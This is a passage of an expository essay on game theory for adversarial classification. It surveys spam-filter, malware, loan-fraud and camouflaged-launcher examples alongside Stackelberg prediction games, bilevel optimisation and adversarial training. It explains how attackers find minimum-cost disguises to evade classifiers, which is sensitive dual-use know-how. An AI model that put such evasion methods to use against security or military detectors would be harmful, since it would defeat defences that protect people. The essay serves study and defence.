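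Hespanha and colleagues conclude that deception becomes useless against an intelligent opponent when manipulation is easy enough. The attacker isn't fooled, but it has lost a working sensor, so the defender is still better off than if it could not manipulate the sensor. If the defender needs all three units together to do much damage, splitting them to set up the deception can weaken it too much to be worthwhile, and the attacker's sensor then keeps some of its value.

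The result suggests a limit to how much a fielder can lose from a bad classifier, since it can always act as it would have without one. But this limit only helps if the fielder realises that the enemy is manipulating the classifier. In the example with 90% detection of exposed units, an attacker who kept striking wherever the sensor found nothing would lose 0.652 against a defender who always used bait, which is worse than having no sensor.

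### Why extra channels make deception harder

R. V. Jones, a British pioneer of scientific intelligence, held that deception gets harder as its target gains channels of information. He added that, within limits, a deceiver who controls more of the channels is more likely to be believed. In *Games, Deception, and Jones' Lemma*, Fuchs and Khargonekar (2011) derive a version of this principle from a zero-sum game.

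In their example, a drug trafficker hides a stash in either a community centre or a warehouse. The police can raid only one, and they consult several informants before choosing. The trafficker can bribe any number of informants to give the same false answer, at a fixed price each. The trafficker does worst if the police raid the warehouse when the drugs are there, and best if they raid the community centre when the drugs are in the warehouse, because that raid turns the neighbourhood against the police.

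Suppose the informants are always right unless bribed. Bribery is worthwhile only if bribing everyone costs no more than the trafficker gains when a raid on the community centre finds nothing instead of the drugs. If that gain is worth 100 and each bribe costs 8, the trafficker will sometimes bribe twelve informants, for a total of 96, but never thirteen, which would cost 104.

While bribery is still worth the money, the trafficker alternates unpredictably between two options. Sometimes he hides the drugs in the community centre and bribes nobody. Otherwise he hides them in the warehouse and bribes every informant to name the community centre. The informants name the community centre in both cases, so the police learn nothing from their reports. Having more informants still helps the police, because the trafficker has to pay more to corrupt twelve of them than two. With a thirteenth informant,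 he stops bribing and always uses the community centre, where a raid does less harm.

The side using the classifier could add channels by combining a camera with radar and an infrared sensor. The benefit depends on whether the enemy must spend separate resources to deceive each one, as the trafficker did. A second image classifier trained on similar photographs may add very little, since the same paint could fool both. Fenaux and colleagues' attackers relied on this kind of overlap when they used stand-in classifiers.

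### Learned classifiers have no known error distribution

The US Naval Research Laboratory applied this approach to machine learning in a project from 2017 to 2020. *Adversarial Online Learning* (Collins and Dasgupta, 2020) describes a game between a program that classifies text and an adversary that alters the text to mislead it. Mistakes and the effort of examining each input lower the program's payoff, and making alterations lowers the adversary's. The researchers also surveyed earlier games of this kind in cyber security, and sorted them by whether they were zero-sum, what the defender knew at the start and how it modelled the attacker.

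In 2019 Collins and Dasgupta built a method that learns a model of the adversary through simulated play, then searches possible sequences of moves for the best reply. On product reviews, business reviews and emails, it cut the cost of classification by 30–40% without reducing accuracy or precision. They suggest that missile detection and radar could also benefit, but the experiments used text and the main gain was in cost, so the results are weak evidence about how often an image classifier would miss a disguised launcher.

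The inspectors' auxiliary game carries over fairly well to a military classifier. Whoever fields the classifier can fix the false-alarm rate, at 3% in the launcher example, and the two sides then compete over the miss rate. That game is zero-sum if the enemy, like the operator choosing a schedule of thefts, cares only about avoiding detection.

The method of calculating the value is much harder to transfer. Inspectors can study their instruments by weighing known quantities many times, and Avenhaus and Zamir assume that the resulting errors are normal with a known spread. A theft changes the average gap but not the spread, so the inspector can calculate the detection probability for any schedule, including one that no operator has ever tried. The inspector can also list every possible schedule, because the amounts must add up to the total. Even so, Avenhaus and Zamir could solve the two-period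 game only numerically when they let the operator abandon a theft after a suspicious first balance and made early detection valuable.

A neural network's errors have no comparable known form. Its score depends on thousands of pixels in combination, so the miss rate for launchers with stripes can't be calculated from the miss rate for launchers under netting. To measure it, someone has to paint the launchers, photograph them and count the misses. The enemy can also search for inputs on which the network fails, while the operator of a nuclear plant can choose how much plutonium to take but can't control the scales' error that day.

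## What happened when a classifier and an adversary were made to play each other?

To count how often a classifier misses disguised launchers, researchers need real launchers, paint and a camera. Email is much easier to disguise, so they can program both sides of the contest and count the misses by computer. Dalvi and colleagues did this in 2004, with a spam filter in place of the military classifier and a spammer in place of the enemy. A miss is a spam message that gets through, and a false alarm is a legitimate message that the filter blocks.

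### The cheapest disguise that works

In the main experiment, the filter gains 1 point for each message it sorts correctly, loses 1 for each spam message it lets through and loses 10 for each legitimate message it blocks. The spammer gains 20 points for each spam message that gets through, minus a penalty for any changes to it. The game isn't zero-sum, because the spammer gains nothing when the filter blocks legitimate mail and the filter gains nothing from the spammer's penalties.

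The filter is a naive Bayes classifier. It counts how often each word appears in known spam and in known legitimate mail, and treats each word as a separate piece of evidence. A message's score is the logarithm of the odds that it is spam. With these payoffs, blocking a message is worthwhile only if the odds exceed (1 + 10)/(1 + 1) = 5.5 to 1, a probability of about 85% and a score of about 1.7.

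A spammer who knows all this can work backwards. Suppose a message scores 4.1, so it has to come down by 2.4. Adding a word costs 1 point, and the three most innocent-looking words available would lower the score by 1.1, 0.9 and 0.7. The spammer needs all three, and pays 3 points to gain 20. If the message had to come down by 25, it would take at least 23 such words. That would cost more than the message is worth, so the spammer would send it unchanged and let the filter block it. (These scores are invented.)

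Dalvi and colleagues call the lowest-cost change that gets a message past the classifier the "minimum cost camouflage". The spammer uses it only if its cost is less than the gain from getting the message through. Changes have a cost because a message with too much added to it no longer sells the product.

### A filter that expects the disguise

The filter's designer can work through the same calculation and predict what the spammer will send. To judge a message x′, naive Bayes needs the probability of seeing x′ if the sender is a spammer. Once the spammer starts disguising messages, this probability becomes:

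P(x′ | spam, after disguise) = the sum of P(x | spam) over every message x that the spammer would send as x′

The sum includes x′ itself if the spammer would have sent it unchanged. An innocent-looking message that is three words away from a typical advertisement now looks suspicious, because the spammer would edit many advertisements into that form. The probabilities for legitimate mail stay the same, since the spammer can't edit other people's messages.

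This calculation assumes that each side knows the other's payoffs, and that the spammer knows the filter's word statistics but thinks the filter makes no allowance for disguise. It also assumes that the designer correctly predicts the spammer's optimal plan, that nobody has tampered with the training mail, and that changing a feature in two steps never leaves the spammer better off than changing it directly.

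Dalvi and colleagues tested both filters on Ling-Spam, a collection of 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones from a linguistics mailing list. The spammer could add up to 20 words, add words totaling up to 200 characters, or replace up to 20 words with synonyms.

| What the spammer did | Spam missed by the ordinary filter | Spam missed by the adversary-aware filter |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94 | |
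| Added words, at a fixed price each | 481 | 93 |
| Added words, priced by length | 477 | 94 |
| Replaced words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

Adding words raised the ordinary filter's miss rate from 19.5% to 100%, while the adversary-aware filter missed 19.3% of the same altered messages. When the spammer used synonyms instead, the adversary-aware filter missed 34.1%. It raised no false alarms when the spammer added words and one when the spammer used synonyms, while the ordinary filter raised two in every case.

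A small change to spam messages can fool a filter that isn't designed to handle disguise. Rios Insua, Naveiro and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, added one word common in legitimate mail to each spam message in another collection, and the share of spam that a similar filter missed rose from 19% to 50%.

### Why 93 misses is not an equilibrium figure

The spammer chose the added words to beat the ordinary filter, f₀, and the experiment then tested the adversary-aware filter, f₁, on the same messages. In the notation used earlier, it measured e(f₁, a*(f₀)), the miss rate of f₁ against the spammer's best response to f₀. Anyone deploying f₁ needs to know e(f₁, a*(f₁)) instead, its miss rate once the spammer has responded to it.

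The formula for the revised probabilities implies that the difference could be enormous. In the model, the spammer never sends a message unchanged if the ordinary filter would block it and disguising it is worthwhile. The aware filter therefore assigns zero probability to a spammer sending such a message undisguised, and treats any that arrive as legitimate. This helps explain the drop in false alarms, because some legitimate messages look like undisguised spam.

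It also leaves an opening for a spammer who stops disguising messages. The ordinary filter caught 387 of the 481 unaltered spam messages. Each of those 387 had a disguise worth using, since all 481 messages got through once the spammer could add words. If the aware filter applied the formula exactly as written, it would let at least those 387 through undisguised, a miss rate of at least 80%. Whoever fields a military classifier could make the same mistake by training it so heavily on netted launchers that it no longer recognised a bare one.

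Rios Insua and colleagues call this way of playing "forward myopic", because each side responds only to the other's last move. Dalvi and colleagues chose it because the number of possible strategies grows so quickly with the number of features that computing an equilibrium is generally infeasible, and because they thought it unrealistic to expect optimal play from a real spammer. Later researchers solved simpler versions of the game. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio, 2016) let both sides adapt fully and computed a Nash equilibrium, which gave a formal reason for the defender to choose its classifier at random.

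### Why the contest went round in circles

Dalvi and colleagues also let the game continue for several rounds. After each round, the spammer used the current filter's decisions to train a naive Bayes copy of it, then found the best disguises against the copy. The filter adapted in turn. The adversary-aware filter did better than plain naive Bayes in every round, but its average payoff kept alternating between two values when the spammer could add words.

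The supply of innocent-looking words caused this. Suppose "phoneme" appears often in the linguists' messages and almost never in spam. The spammer adds it to every message, so the next filter stops treating it as a sign of legitimate mail. The spammer then switches to other words. Now only linguists are writing "phoneme", so the filter after that treats it as a sign of legitimate mail again, and the spammer goes back to it.

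Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues proved in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (2022) that a similar cycle can go on forever. Their classifier adds up weighted features, and the adversary can shift each feature by up to a fixed amount. If a feature averages +0.01 in one class and −0.01 in the other, an adversary who can shift it by 0.02 can swap the two averages, so that the feature indicates the wrong class. Retraining on the shifted data reverses the feature's weight, the adversary then shifts the feature in the other direction, and the next retraining reverses the weight again. This continues indefinitely if the classifier relies on enough weak features like this one.

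The game does have an equilibrium, and the only classifier in it gives zero weight to every feature that the adversary can shift this far. The proof doesn't strictly cover Dalvi's game, where words are either present or absent and the spammer can alter only spam, but the back-and-forth there has the same cause.

Balcan and colleagues set a classifier against an adversary on artificial data. One feature was right 70% of the time and hard for the adversary to shift, while 2,000 others were weak and easy to shift. Alternating between attack and retraining produced a classifier that was right 100% of the time on untouched data and 0% of the time under attack. Solving for the equilibrium directly produced one that was right 70% of the time in both cases. Someone who chose between the two by testing them on a random sample of untouched data would have picked the one that failed under attack.

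The cycle in Dalvi's game depends on each new filter learning only from the latest round of mail, so keeping old disguises in the training data might prevent the cycle. Jurečková, Jureček and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models*, tried this with detectors for three families of malicious software. The attacker was a program that altered files without changing what they did. After one round of retraining, a fresh attack got 6%, 45% and 90% of the files past the three detectors. After a few more rounds, with every earlier attack kept in the training data, those rates fell to 0%, 2% and 0%.

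The figures after one round are good evidence that retraining against an earlier disguise may offer little protection against a new one. The near-zero figures are less secure because Jurečková and colleagues used only 250 malicious files per family, divided between training and testing, and used the same attack program in every round. A different program might still evade the classifier.

Some contests do not settle when both sides keep learning. Bagunu (2026), in *No Convergence in Learned Eavesdropping-Detection Dynamics for BB84 Quantum Key Distribution*, simulated an eavesdropper and a detector on a quantum-encrypted link. Their results were still fluctuating after twenty rounds. The fluctuations were about as large as the variation from repeatedly retraining one side against a fixed opponent, so they may be mostly noise from the learning process rather than a true cycle. In either case,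 a good result could reflect a lucky round, and Bagunu concludes that no single round is enough to certify a learned detector.

### Looking for the end of the contest

Kantarcioglu, Xi and Clifton, in *A Game Theoretical Framework for Adversarial Learning*, argued that the contest Dalvi and colleagues described could end, because each side's changes also have drawbacks for that side. For example, a detector might look for hijacked computers by counting the emails each computer sends. The attacker could escape notice by sending almost none, but would earn almost nothing. The defender could lower the alarm threshold, but would flag too many ordinary users. The contest stops at a volume and threshold where neither side would gain by changing.

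Kantarcıoğlu, Xi and Clifton (2010), in *Classifier evaluation and attribute selection against active adversaries*, turned this idea into a way of choosing features. The defender first settles on a set of features and a type of classifier. The game then has two moves:

1. The adversary chooses how to transform its items, knowing that larger changes leave less profit per item.
2. The defender sees the transformed items and retrains the classifier to be as accurate as possible against them.

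The adversary expects the classifier to be retrained, so it picks the transformation that will benefit it most afterwards. The equilibrium error rate is the retrained classifier's error rate on data transformed this way.

Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues search for it with simulated annealing, which tries random changes and keeps those that raise the adversary's profit. Early in the search, it also accepts some changes that lower the profit, which helps it avoid getting stuck. The search is slow when there are many features because each candidate requires a retrained classifier, so they also offer a shortcut that treats each feature separately. The shortcut can be inaccurate. In one test with two features, it gave an error rate of 3.4% when the exact figure was 5.6%.

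The adversary is the leader in this game, which favours the defender, just as the fielder missed fewer launchers when the enemy had to move first. The method therefore suits a defender who can retrain before a new disguise does much damage. (Brückner and Scheffer's Stackelberg prediction games put the classifier first instead.)

An example with three features shows why the ranking can change. Each feature follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 in both classes, and the two classes are equally common. The distance between each feature's two curves determines its starting error rate, shown below.

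| Feature | Distance between the class averages | Profit lost per unit of change | Error before any change | Error at equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 16% | 16% |
| 2 | 2.5 | 0.45 | 11% | 13% |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 7% | 23% |

Feature 3 is the best before the adversary reacts and the worst afterwards, because the adversary can change it freely. Feature 1 is the hardest to change, but it separates the classes poorly. Feature 2 does best at equilibrium because it separates the classes reasonably well and is reasonably hard to change.

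The drop in accuracy can be much steeper. In a simulation with five features, one pair had an error rate of 2.3% before the adversary reacted and 29.7% afterwards, by the shortcut method. Since 30% of the items were bad, a classifier that let everything through would have done almost as well. Another pair started with a higher error rate, 7.7%, but it rose only to 12.5%.

### A test on loan applications

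Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues then applied the method to 5,850 records from the online lender Lending Club, where the adversary is an applicant who misstates their finances to get a loan. The company reliably checked credit reports but never checked some claims, such as home ownership. With no misstatements, the classifier was right 89.95% of the time.

When applicants could change any feature for free, accuracy fell to just over 61%. Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues then assumed that improving any of five credit-related features by one level, such as moving up one credit-score band, would cost $500. Accuracy at the estimated equilibrium was 72.28%, and it stayed close to that at costs of $300, $400 and $600. A classifier using only the half of the features that held up best was 70.92% accurate, so the other half added little.

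These figures are more useful as an illustration of the method than as a measure of fraud. To get enough bad loans, the researchers included applications that the company had removed for various reasons, then cut the applicants' incomes to a third and tripled their debt-to-income ratios. This probably made good and bad applications easier to tell apart at the start. The adversary's moves also came from the shortcut, not from real applicants.

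### What carries over to launchers

The numbers from these experiments are a poor guide to how a modern image classifier would perform, but some of the reasoning applies directly. A launcher crew can only use disguises that leave the launcher able to fire, just as a spammer can only use changes that leave the advertisement able to sell. Whoever fields the classifier can also consider how hard it would be for the enemy to change each feature. Even if paint separates launchers from lorries very well in training images, it may be a poor feature to depend on, because a crew can repaint a launcher in a day but would find it harder to alter its length.

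This is harder to act on with a neural network, which learns its own features from the pixels, so the fielder can't remove paint from a list of features. The fielder could instead vary the paint on both launchers and lorries in the training images, so that paint no longer helps to tell them apart. The adversary's equilibrium move in Balcan and colleagues' game has the same effect, because it shifts each easily changed feature until its average is the same in both classes.

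A larger difference between spam and war is the feedback the attacker gets. Spammers often refine their methods by seeing which messages get through, according to *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection* (2025). A crew whose launcher survives may not know whether the disguise worked or no drone was observing it. Even for spam, Lowd and Meek considered it unrealistic in *Adversarial Learning* to assume that the attacker knows the classifier perfectly, and they studied attackers who learn about it by sending queries.

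A military that fields a classifier also gets less feedback on its misses than a spam filter's designers do. Email users report the spam that reaches them, so the designers soon have examples of what the filter missed. When a drone's classifier misses a launcher, no one sends the military a picture of it. Dalvi's repeated game and Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues' method both let the defender see the adversary's latest disguise before retraining, but a military may have to wait much longer to see it.

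## How is the fielder's best commitment computed?

A military that can't count on seeing the enemy's latest disguise has to predict it while choosing the classifier. With two models and three presentations, a table of miss rates is enough. But no table can list every version of a classifier with thousands of adjustable weights, or every way the enemy can alter an object. *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2011) shows how to choose the weights for one family of classifiers, using spam filters as the example.

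### One optimisation inside another

The filter in their Stackelberg prediction game describes each message by a list of numbers x that encode features such as which words it contains. It multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results to get the message's score, w·x, and blocks the message if the score is positive. The designer, who corresponds to the fielder, moves first by choosing the weights w. The senders see the weights and then change each message x to x′.

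Each side tries to keep its own cost low:

- Designer: average of L(w·x′, y) + (λ/2) × ‖w‖²
- Senders: average of S(w·x′) + (ρ/2) × average of ‖x′ − x‖²

L penalises the designer when a score does not match the label y, and S penalises the senders for high scores, which get messages blocked. λ controls the penalty on ‖w‖², the sum of the squared weights. This penalty makes the filter less likely to rely on quirks of a few training messages. ρ controls the penalty on ‖x′ − x‖², the sum of the squared changes to a message. Because the changes are squared, doubling a change quadruples its penalty.

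The designer can't calculate its own cost for a given w without first solving the senders' problem. If BR(w) is the set of altered messages that minimise the senders' cost, the designer has to find

min over w of max over X′ in BR(w) of the designer's cost,

where X′ stands for all the altered messages together and the "max" breaks ties pessimistically. Mathematicians call a problem with this nested structure two-level, or bilevel, optimisation.

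### Why the senders' response has a simple form

A sender gains only by lowering the score but pays for every change to the message. Any change that leaves the score as it was is therefore wasted effort, and the best alteration moves the message straight along the weight vector:

x′ = x − (S′/ρ) × w

Here S′ is the slope of S at the altered score, which measures how much the sender would gain by lowering the score slightly more. The sender changes the message more when this gain is large and less when the message is hard to change.

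Suppose two features have weights 2 and 1, ρ is 2.5 and S′ is 1. The sender lowers the first feature by 0.8 and the second by 0.4, so the score falls by 2 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.4 = 2. Lowering the first feature alone by 1 would also reduce the score by 2, but the total squared change would be 1 instead of 0.8.

With this result, the designer can replace all the unknown features of an altered message with one unknown number, the distance it moves. This saves most of the computation, since the messages in Brückner and Scheffer's experiments had between 214,839 and 582,100 features. The best response is also unique in terms of features, so ties no longer matter.

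The formula depends on S being a smooth curve that never bends downwards, and on the senders being able to produce any combination of features. The second condition is hard to meet in practice. A sender can't remove 0.8 of a word, and a launcher crew may have no disguise that changes the classifier's features in exactly the proportions of its weights. The formula is then only a rough guide to what the crew would do. Even when both conditions hold, the designer's remaining problem can have several local optima, choices that no small adjustment would improve. Standard software finds one of these, which may not be the best choice overall.

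### A wider margin for the side that will move

In the simplest version, S is the score itself. Its slope is always 1, so every message's score falls by the same amount, κ = ‖w‖²/ρ.

A support vector machine is a classifier trained to leave a clear gap between two classes. Ordinarily, the designer trains it to give spam a score of at least 1 and legitimate mail a score of at most −1. Here the designer wants those scores to hold after the senders have changed their messages. Because the changes lower each score by κ, the original spam has to score at least 1 + κ, while the original legitimate mail may score as much as −1 + κ. If κ is 0.5, the targets are 1.5 and −0.5, so the spam target is three times as far from the dividing line at zero as the legitimate target. Brückner and Scheffer show that this is the same as an existing method, the support vector machine with uneven margins. As the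 penalty for changing messages grows, κ shrinks to zero and the method becomes an ordinary support vector machine.

A launcher detector built this way would allow for the drop in a launcher's score when its crew disguises it. It would also put buses closer to the threshold, which could cause more false alarms, because bus drivers have no reason to lower their buses' scores. The general form of the game can account for this by giving each item its own factor for how much its owner cares about the score. Setting that factor close to zero for buses restores their margin to almost 1.

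Brückner and Scheffer's other main version uses the logistic loss, S(z) = log(1 + e^z), whose slope is close to 1 for high scores and close to 0 for low ones. With the parameters from the two-feature example, a message that scores 3 drops to 1.4, but one that scores −3 drops only to −3.1. The simpler version would lower both scores by 2.

In the logistic version, senders therefore leave most legitimate mail alone, even though they all have the same cost formula. When ρ was 4, the senders in the model added about 15 words to the average spam message and deleted about 18, but changed only three words in the average legitimate message. When ρ was 1,024, they changed fewer than two words even in spam.

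### What the email experiments measured

Brückner and Scheffer tested the filters on four collections of email, each with between 75,496 and 169,612 messages. Three covered several years, and the fourth, TREC 2007, covered about three months. They drew 200 spam and 200 legitimate messages from the oldest 4,000 in each collection, trained every filter on them, and repeated this 20 times. They then divided the later mail in each collection into 20 batches by date, 80 in all. They scored each filter by combining the share of spam it caught with the share of blocked messages that were spam.

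The table counts the batches on which the logistic version did significantly better or worse than another method.

| Compared with | Better | Worse | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary support vector machine | 69 | 6 | 5 |
| Ordinary logistic regression | 57 | 5 | 18 |
| Stackelberg game, worst-case senders | 48 | 9 | 23 |
| Stackelberg game, linear version | 23 | 10 | 47 |
| Nash model | 16 | 14 | 50 |

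The Nash model, in which the filter and the senders choose at the same time, did about as well as the logistic Stackelberg version. It beat the ordinary support vector machine on 72 batches and lost to it on none. The experiments are therefore good evidence that anticipating the senders' reaction helps, but they give little reason to prefer a model in which the filter moves first. The worst-case version, whose senders want only to make the filter fail, did poorly, which supports Brückner and Scheffer's view that zero-sum models are too pessimistic for spam.

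On TREC 2007 no method had a clear edge. Brückner and Scheffer think the mail barely changed over such a short period, which left little change for a game model to predict. The game models' advantage over ordinary filters also shrank as the training set grew from 50 messages to 3,200. The 80 batches came from only four collections, so they amount to far fewer than 80 independent tests.

A more basic limitation is that these experiments tested each filter on later mail from spammers who had never encountered it. Those spammers were responding to whatever filters were in use at the time. Like Dalvi and colleagues' figure of 93 misses, the results therefore don't give a filter's error rate once spammers have responded to that filter. That rate could be much higher.

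### Why the general problem is so hard

When the enemy's response has no simple formula, a small change in the classifier can make the enemy switch abruptly from one presentation to another. Suppose the fielder can set a classifier parameter anywhere between 0 and 1. The enemy's payoff equals the setting if it nets its launchers and one minus the setting if it disguises them. The classifier misses 10% of netted launchers and 60% of disguised ones. Below 0.5 the enemy uses disguise, so the miss rate stays at 60%. Just above 0.5 the enemy switches to netting, and the miss rate drops to 10%. A program that starts at 0.2 and tries slightly higher and lower settings finds the same miss rate at each, which gives no sign that a much better setting exists.

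Bolte, Lê and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric and computational hardness of bilevel programming*, proved that such jumps can arise even when smooth formulas describe both sides' costs. They also showed that if the follower's cost is strongly convex, meaning shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point, the best response changes smoothly as the leader's choice changes. Brückner and Scheffer's squared penalty on change gives the senders' cost this shape. A cost that is only convex may have a flat bottom, so it does much less to prevent jumps.

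Two-level problems are also computationally hard. Even when every formula is linear, the problem is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for solving all cases would also give fast methods for a huge class of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Bolte and colleagues proved that with polynomial formulas the problem is harder still, one level above NP. A computer can quickly check a proposed solution to a problem in NP, but to check a proposed classifier in a two-level problem, it would have to find the enemy's best response, which can itself be a hard search. These results describe the worst cases, and a particular fielder's problem may be much easier.

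A solver can also give a badly wrong answer while appearing to work well. *On a Computationally Ill-Behaved Bilevel Problem* (Beck, Bienstock and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which the leader chooses two numbers, say between 1 and 10, and the follower has a tiny reason to prefer one particular response. The leader can get at most 9. Numerical solvers for problems of this kind must tolerate some error in the follower's constraints, and a tolerance of just 0.00000001 can hide the follower's reason, so that the follower seems indifferent between many responses. If the solver breaks this apparent tie optimistically, it reports a result of 20 for the leader, and if it breaks it pessimistically, it reports −2. A leader who took either recommendation would get 0 from the real follower. This can happen when the follower's problem has only eight variables, and even with a smaller tolerance,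 it can happen again if the problem has a few more.

### What recent solvers can do

The most complete progress concerns a version of the game in which both sides use squared errors. The learner predicts a number, such as the quality of a wine, and a seller who wants the prediction to be z alters the wine's recorded features. If γ is the price of change and α = ‖w‖²/γ, the prediction after the seller's best response is

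(w·x + αz)/(1 + α).

The formula is a weighted average of the honest prediction and the prediction the seller wants. If the honest prediction is 5, the seller wants 8 and α is 0.5, the result is 6. The learner can put this formula into its own cost function, which turns the two-level problem into an ordinary one.

Other researchers found a change of variables that makes this ordinary problem equivalent to finding the best point on the surface of a sphere. *Low-Complexity Algorithm for Stackelberg Prediction Games with Global Optimality* (Wei, Xu and colleagues, 2026) solves it by alternating between a step that ignores the sphere and a step that moves the point back onto it. On wine, building and insurance data with simulated manipulation, the final objective value was within 0.01% of the value from a slower method that guarantees the best answer. On artificial data with 15,000 examples and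 30,000 features, where nearly all the values were zero, the new algorithm took 0.7 seconds and the slower method took 342 seconds. A rival algorithm was faster when there were many more examples than features.

Speed is no longer an obstacle for this version of the game, but the method works only for linear predictors and squared errors, so a fielder couldn't use it to choose the weights of a whole neural network.

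Tong, Yu and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Regression with Multiple Learners*, extended the squared-error game to several learners who face a single attacker. This resembles a coalition whose members each field their own classifier against an enemy who can paint each launcher only once. The learners' exact losses were too complicated to work with, so they replaced each with a simpler formula that errs on the safe side, since it can overstate the loss but never understate it. The simplified game has exactly one equilibrium in which all the learners use the same model, and a computer can find it efficiently. That model may not be the best choice in the original game.

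Benfield and colleagues instead dropped the assumptions that the adversary's cost is convex and that its best response is unique in their 2024 pessimistic model, described earlier. Their solver looks for a point that satisfies a set of equations. Under suitable conditions, every local optimum satisfies these equations, but points that aren't optimal can too. The solution is therefore not guaranteed to be the best commitment, and the adversary's response in it is not guaranteed to be the adversary's best.

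They trained on the oldest 2,000 items in a collection of emails and another of product reviews, and tested on later years. On email, their classifier beat Brückner and Scheffer's in every year from 2003, for at least one setting of how much data the adversary could generate. On reviews, Brückner and Scheffer's did better from 2004 to 2006, and the new classifier matched or beat it from 2007, again for at least one setting. A designer would have to choose the setting before seeing the later data, so these comparisons favor the new method. The results also varied a lot with the solver's starting point.

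This variation arose partly because the simulated adversary could produce nonsense. Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial training with restricted data manipulation*, give the example of a spam message that says an account has been compromised. Rewording it slightly gets it past a simple filter. A string of random letters scores even better on the adversary's own measure, but it would be useless to a spammer. Benfield and colleagues therefore required each altered message to stay similar to the original.

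With a strict limit on similarity, classifiers trained from 100 different starting points performed much more consistently than without one. The loosest limit tested gave the worst typical performance. The improvement over the 2024 model's best results was smaller. For a fielder, the equivalent of random letters would be a launcher in so many pieces that no classifier could recognise it and no crew could fire it. Training against such cases could make the classifier worse at finding launchers that still work.

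General-purpose solvers are improving too. *A Fast and High-Accuracy Finite-Time Sliding-Mode Algorithm for Computing Local Stackelberg Equilibria* (2026) notes that methods that follow the slope of each side's objective function can cycle, diverge or stop at a point that isn't an equilibrium. Its method avoided this in all 500 trials and took a median of 26 steps, compared with 456 for the next-fastest methods that also succeeded every time. But it finds local equilibria, which small changes can't improve, so a fielder who used it could still miss a much better classifier of a different kind.

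### Adversarial training as a game

Engineers who build neural networks often solve a two-level problem without calling it one. In adversarial training, a computer takes each training image and searches for the small alteration that most increases the network's loss. It then adjusts the network's weights to reduce the loss on the altered images, and repeats the process many times. The aim is to find

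min over networks of the average, over images, of the max loss over permitted alterations.

Gao and colleagues prove that the exact solution is the classifier's equilibrium move in their zero-sum Stackelberg game. Their game sets a fixed limit on the size of each alteration, whereas Brückner and Scheffer's penalizes change. The solution is therefore the best commitment against alterations within that limit, but it offers no guarantee against a net or a tarpaulin, which changes far more of the image.

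A network can also have a lower average loss than another and still make more mistakes. Suppose the loss is the highest score for a wrong label minus the score for the right one, so that a negative loss means the network labeled the image correctly. A network with losses of −1 and −1 on two images gets both right, while one with losses of −10 and +1 gets one wrong but has the lower average. This calls for some caution about Gao and colleagues' statement that, with this loss, the equilibrium network gets the largest possible share of images right under every permitted alteration. A fielder should therefore count errors directly when comparing trained networks.

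In practice, neither the search for alterations nor the training of the network reaches an exact optimum. If training stops at a network that isn't the best available, the fielder loses some performance, but that network's true worst-case error rate is still a valid ceiling. If the search misses the worst alterations, the measured error rate is too low to serve as a ceiling, and a network may look robust only because the search failed. Gao and colleagues note that many published defences later proved vulnerable to new attacks.

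A known limit on the search error would preserve much of the guarantee. Suppose the search always came within 2 percentage points of a network's true worst case, and the fielder chose the network with the lowest measured worst case. That measurement can't exceed the true worst case of the best network, so the chosen network's true worst case would be at most 2 points above the best achievable. But a search that just follows the slope of the loss has no such limit.

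When the game isn't zero-sum, even a very accurate search for the enemy's best response can mislead the fielder about the miss rate. Suppose the enemy values disguise at 50.1 and netting at 50, and the model misses 60% of disguised launchers and 10% of netted ones. If the search returns netting, its answer is within 0.1 of the enemy's highest payoff, but the fielder will expect a miss rate of 10% when the enemy's true best response, disguise, would make it 60%.

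## What must be assumed about what the enemy knows and how fast it reacts?

The fielder has to assume how much the enemy knows in order to work out its best response to a classifier. In most of the games so far, the enemy sees the whole model before choosing its response. Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2012), in *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems*, call this "usually a pessimistic approximation of reality". Their examples are email providers and credit card companies, which don't publish full details of their defences; armies publish even less.

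In a zero-sum game, assuming an informed enemy can only err on the safe side, because it gives an upper limit on the miss rate. But that limit may be much too high, and a military that relies on it may reject a model that would have worked well. To justify a lower figure, the military needs a reason to think the enemy will stay ignorant.

### What a secret is worth

If the enemy in the launcher game knows both models' miss rates but not which model the drones carry, its choice between netting and disguise depends on how likely it thinks model A is. The two work equally well when that probability is 2/7, so the enemy chooses one if its estimate is higher and the other if its estimate is lower.

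| Enemy's estimate of the chance of model A | Enemy's choice | Model A misses | Model B misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 2/7 | Disguise | 60% | 20% |
| Less than 2/7 | Netting | 10% | 40% |

A military that deploys model B against an enemy that expects model A misses 20% of launchers instead of 40%. The 20% miss rate is real, but it lasts only until the enemy learns that model B is in use.

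That may not be long, because the enemy can learn from its losses. Suppose it starts by thinking the two models equally likely, and disguises its launchers. Model B detects 80% of disguised launchers and model A only 40%, so each detection halves the odds that the drones carry model A. After two detections, the enemy's estimate of the probability of model A has fallen from 1/2 to 1/3 to 1/5. That is below 2/7, so the enemy switches to netting and model B's miss rate doubles. If the drones do carry model B, there is a 64% chance that they detect the first two disguised launchers they encounter. This calculation favors the enemy by assuming that it knows both models' miss rates and is sure that a drone, not an informer, gave each launcher away.

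A leak also undoes the benefit of choosing the model at random. If the enemy always learns which model was chosen, it uses disguise against model A and nets against model B, and the average miss rate is 2/7 × 60% + 5/7 × 40% ≈ 45.7%, which is worse than the 40% from deploying model B openly. If the chance of a leak is λ, the average is 31.4% + λ × 14.3%, so choosing at random is better than deploying model B openly only if λ is below 60%.

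### How much access an attacker needs

Computer scientists sort attackers by their access to the target model, and *Defense That Attacks* (2025) describes the usual levels. An attacker with full access has the model's weights and can calculate which changes to an image will mislead the model. A query-based attacker can only submit images and observe the answers. A transfer attacker can't query the target and has to develop the attack on a stand-in model.

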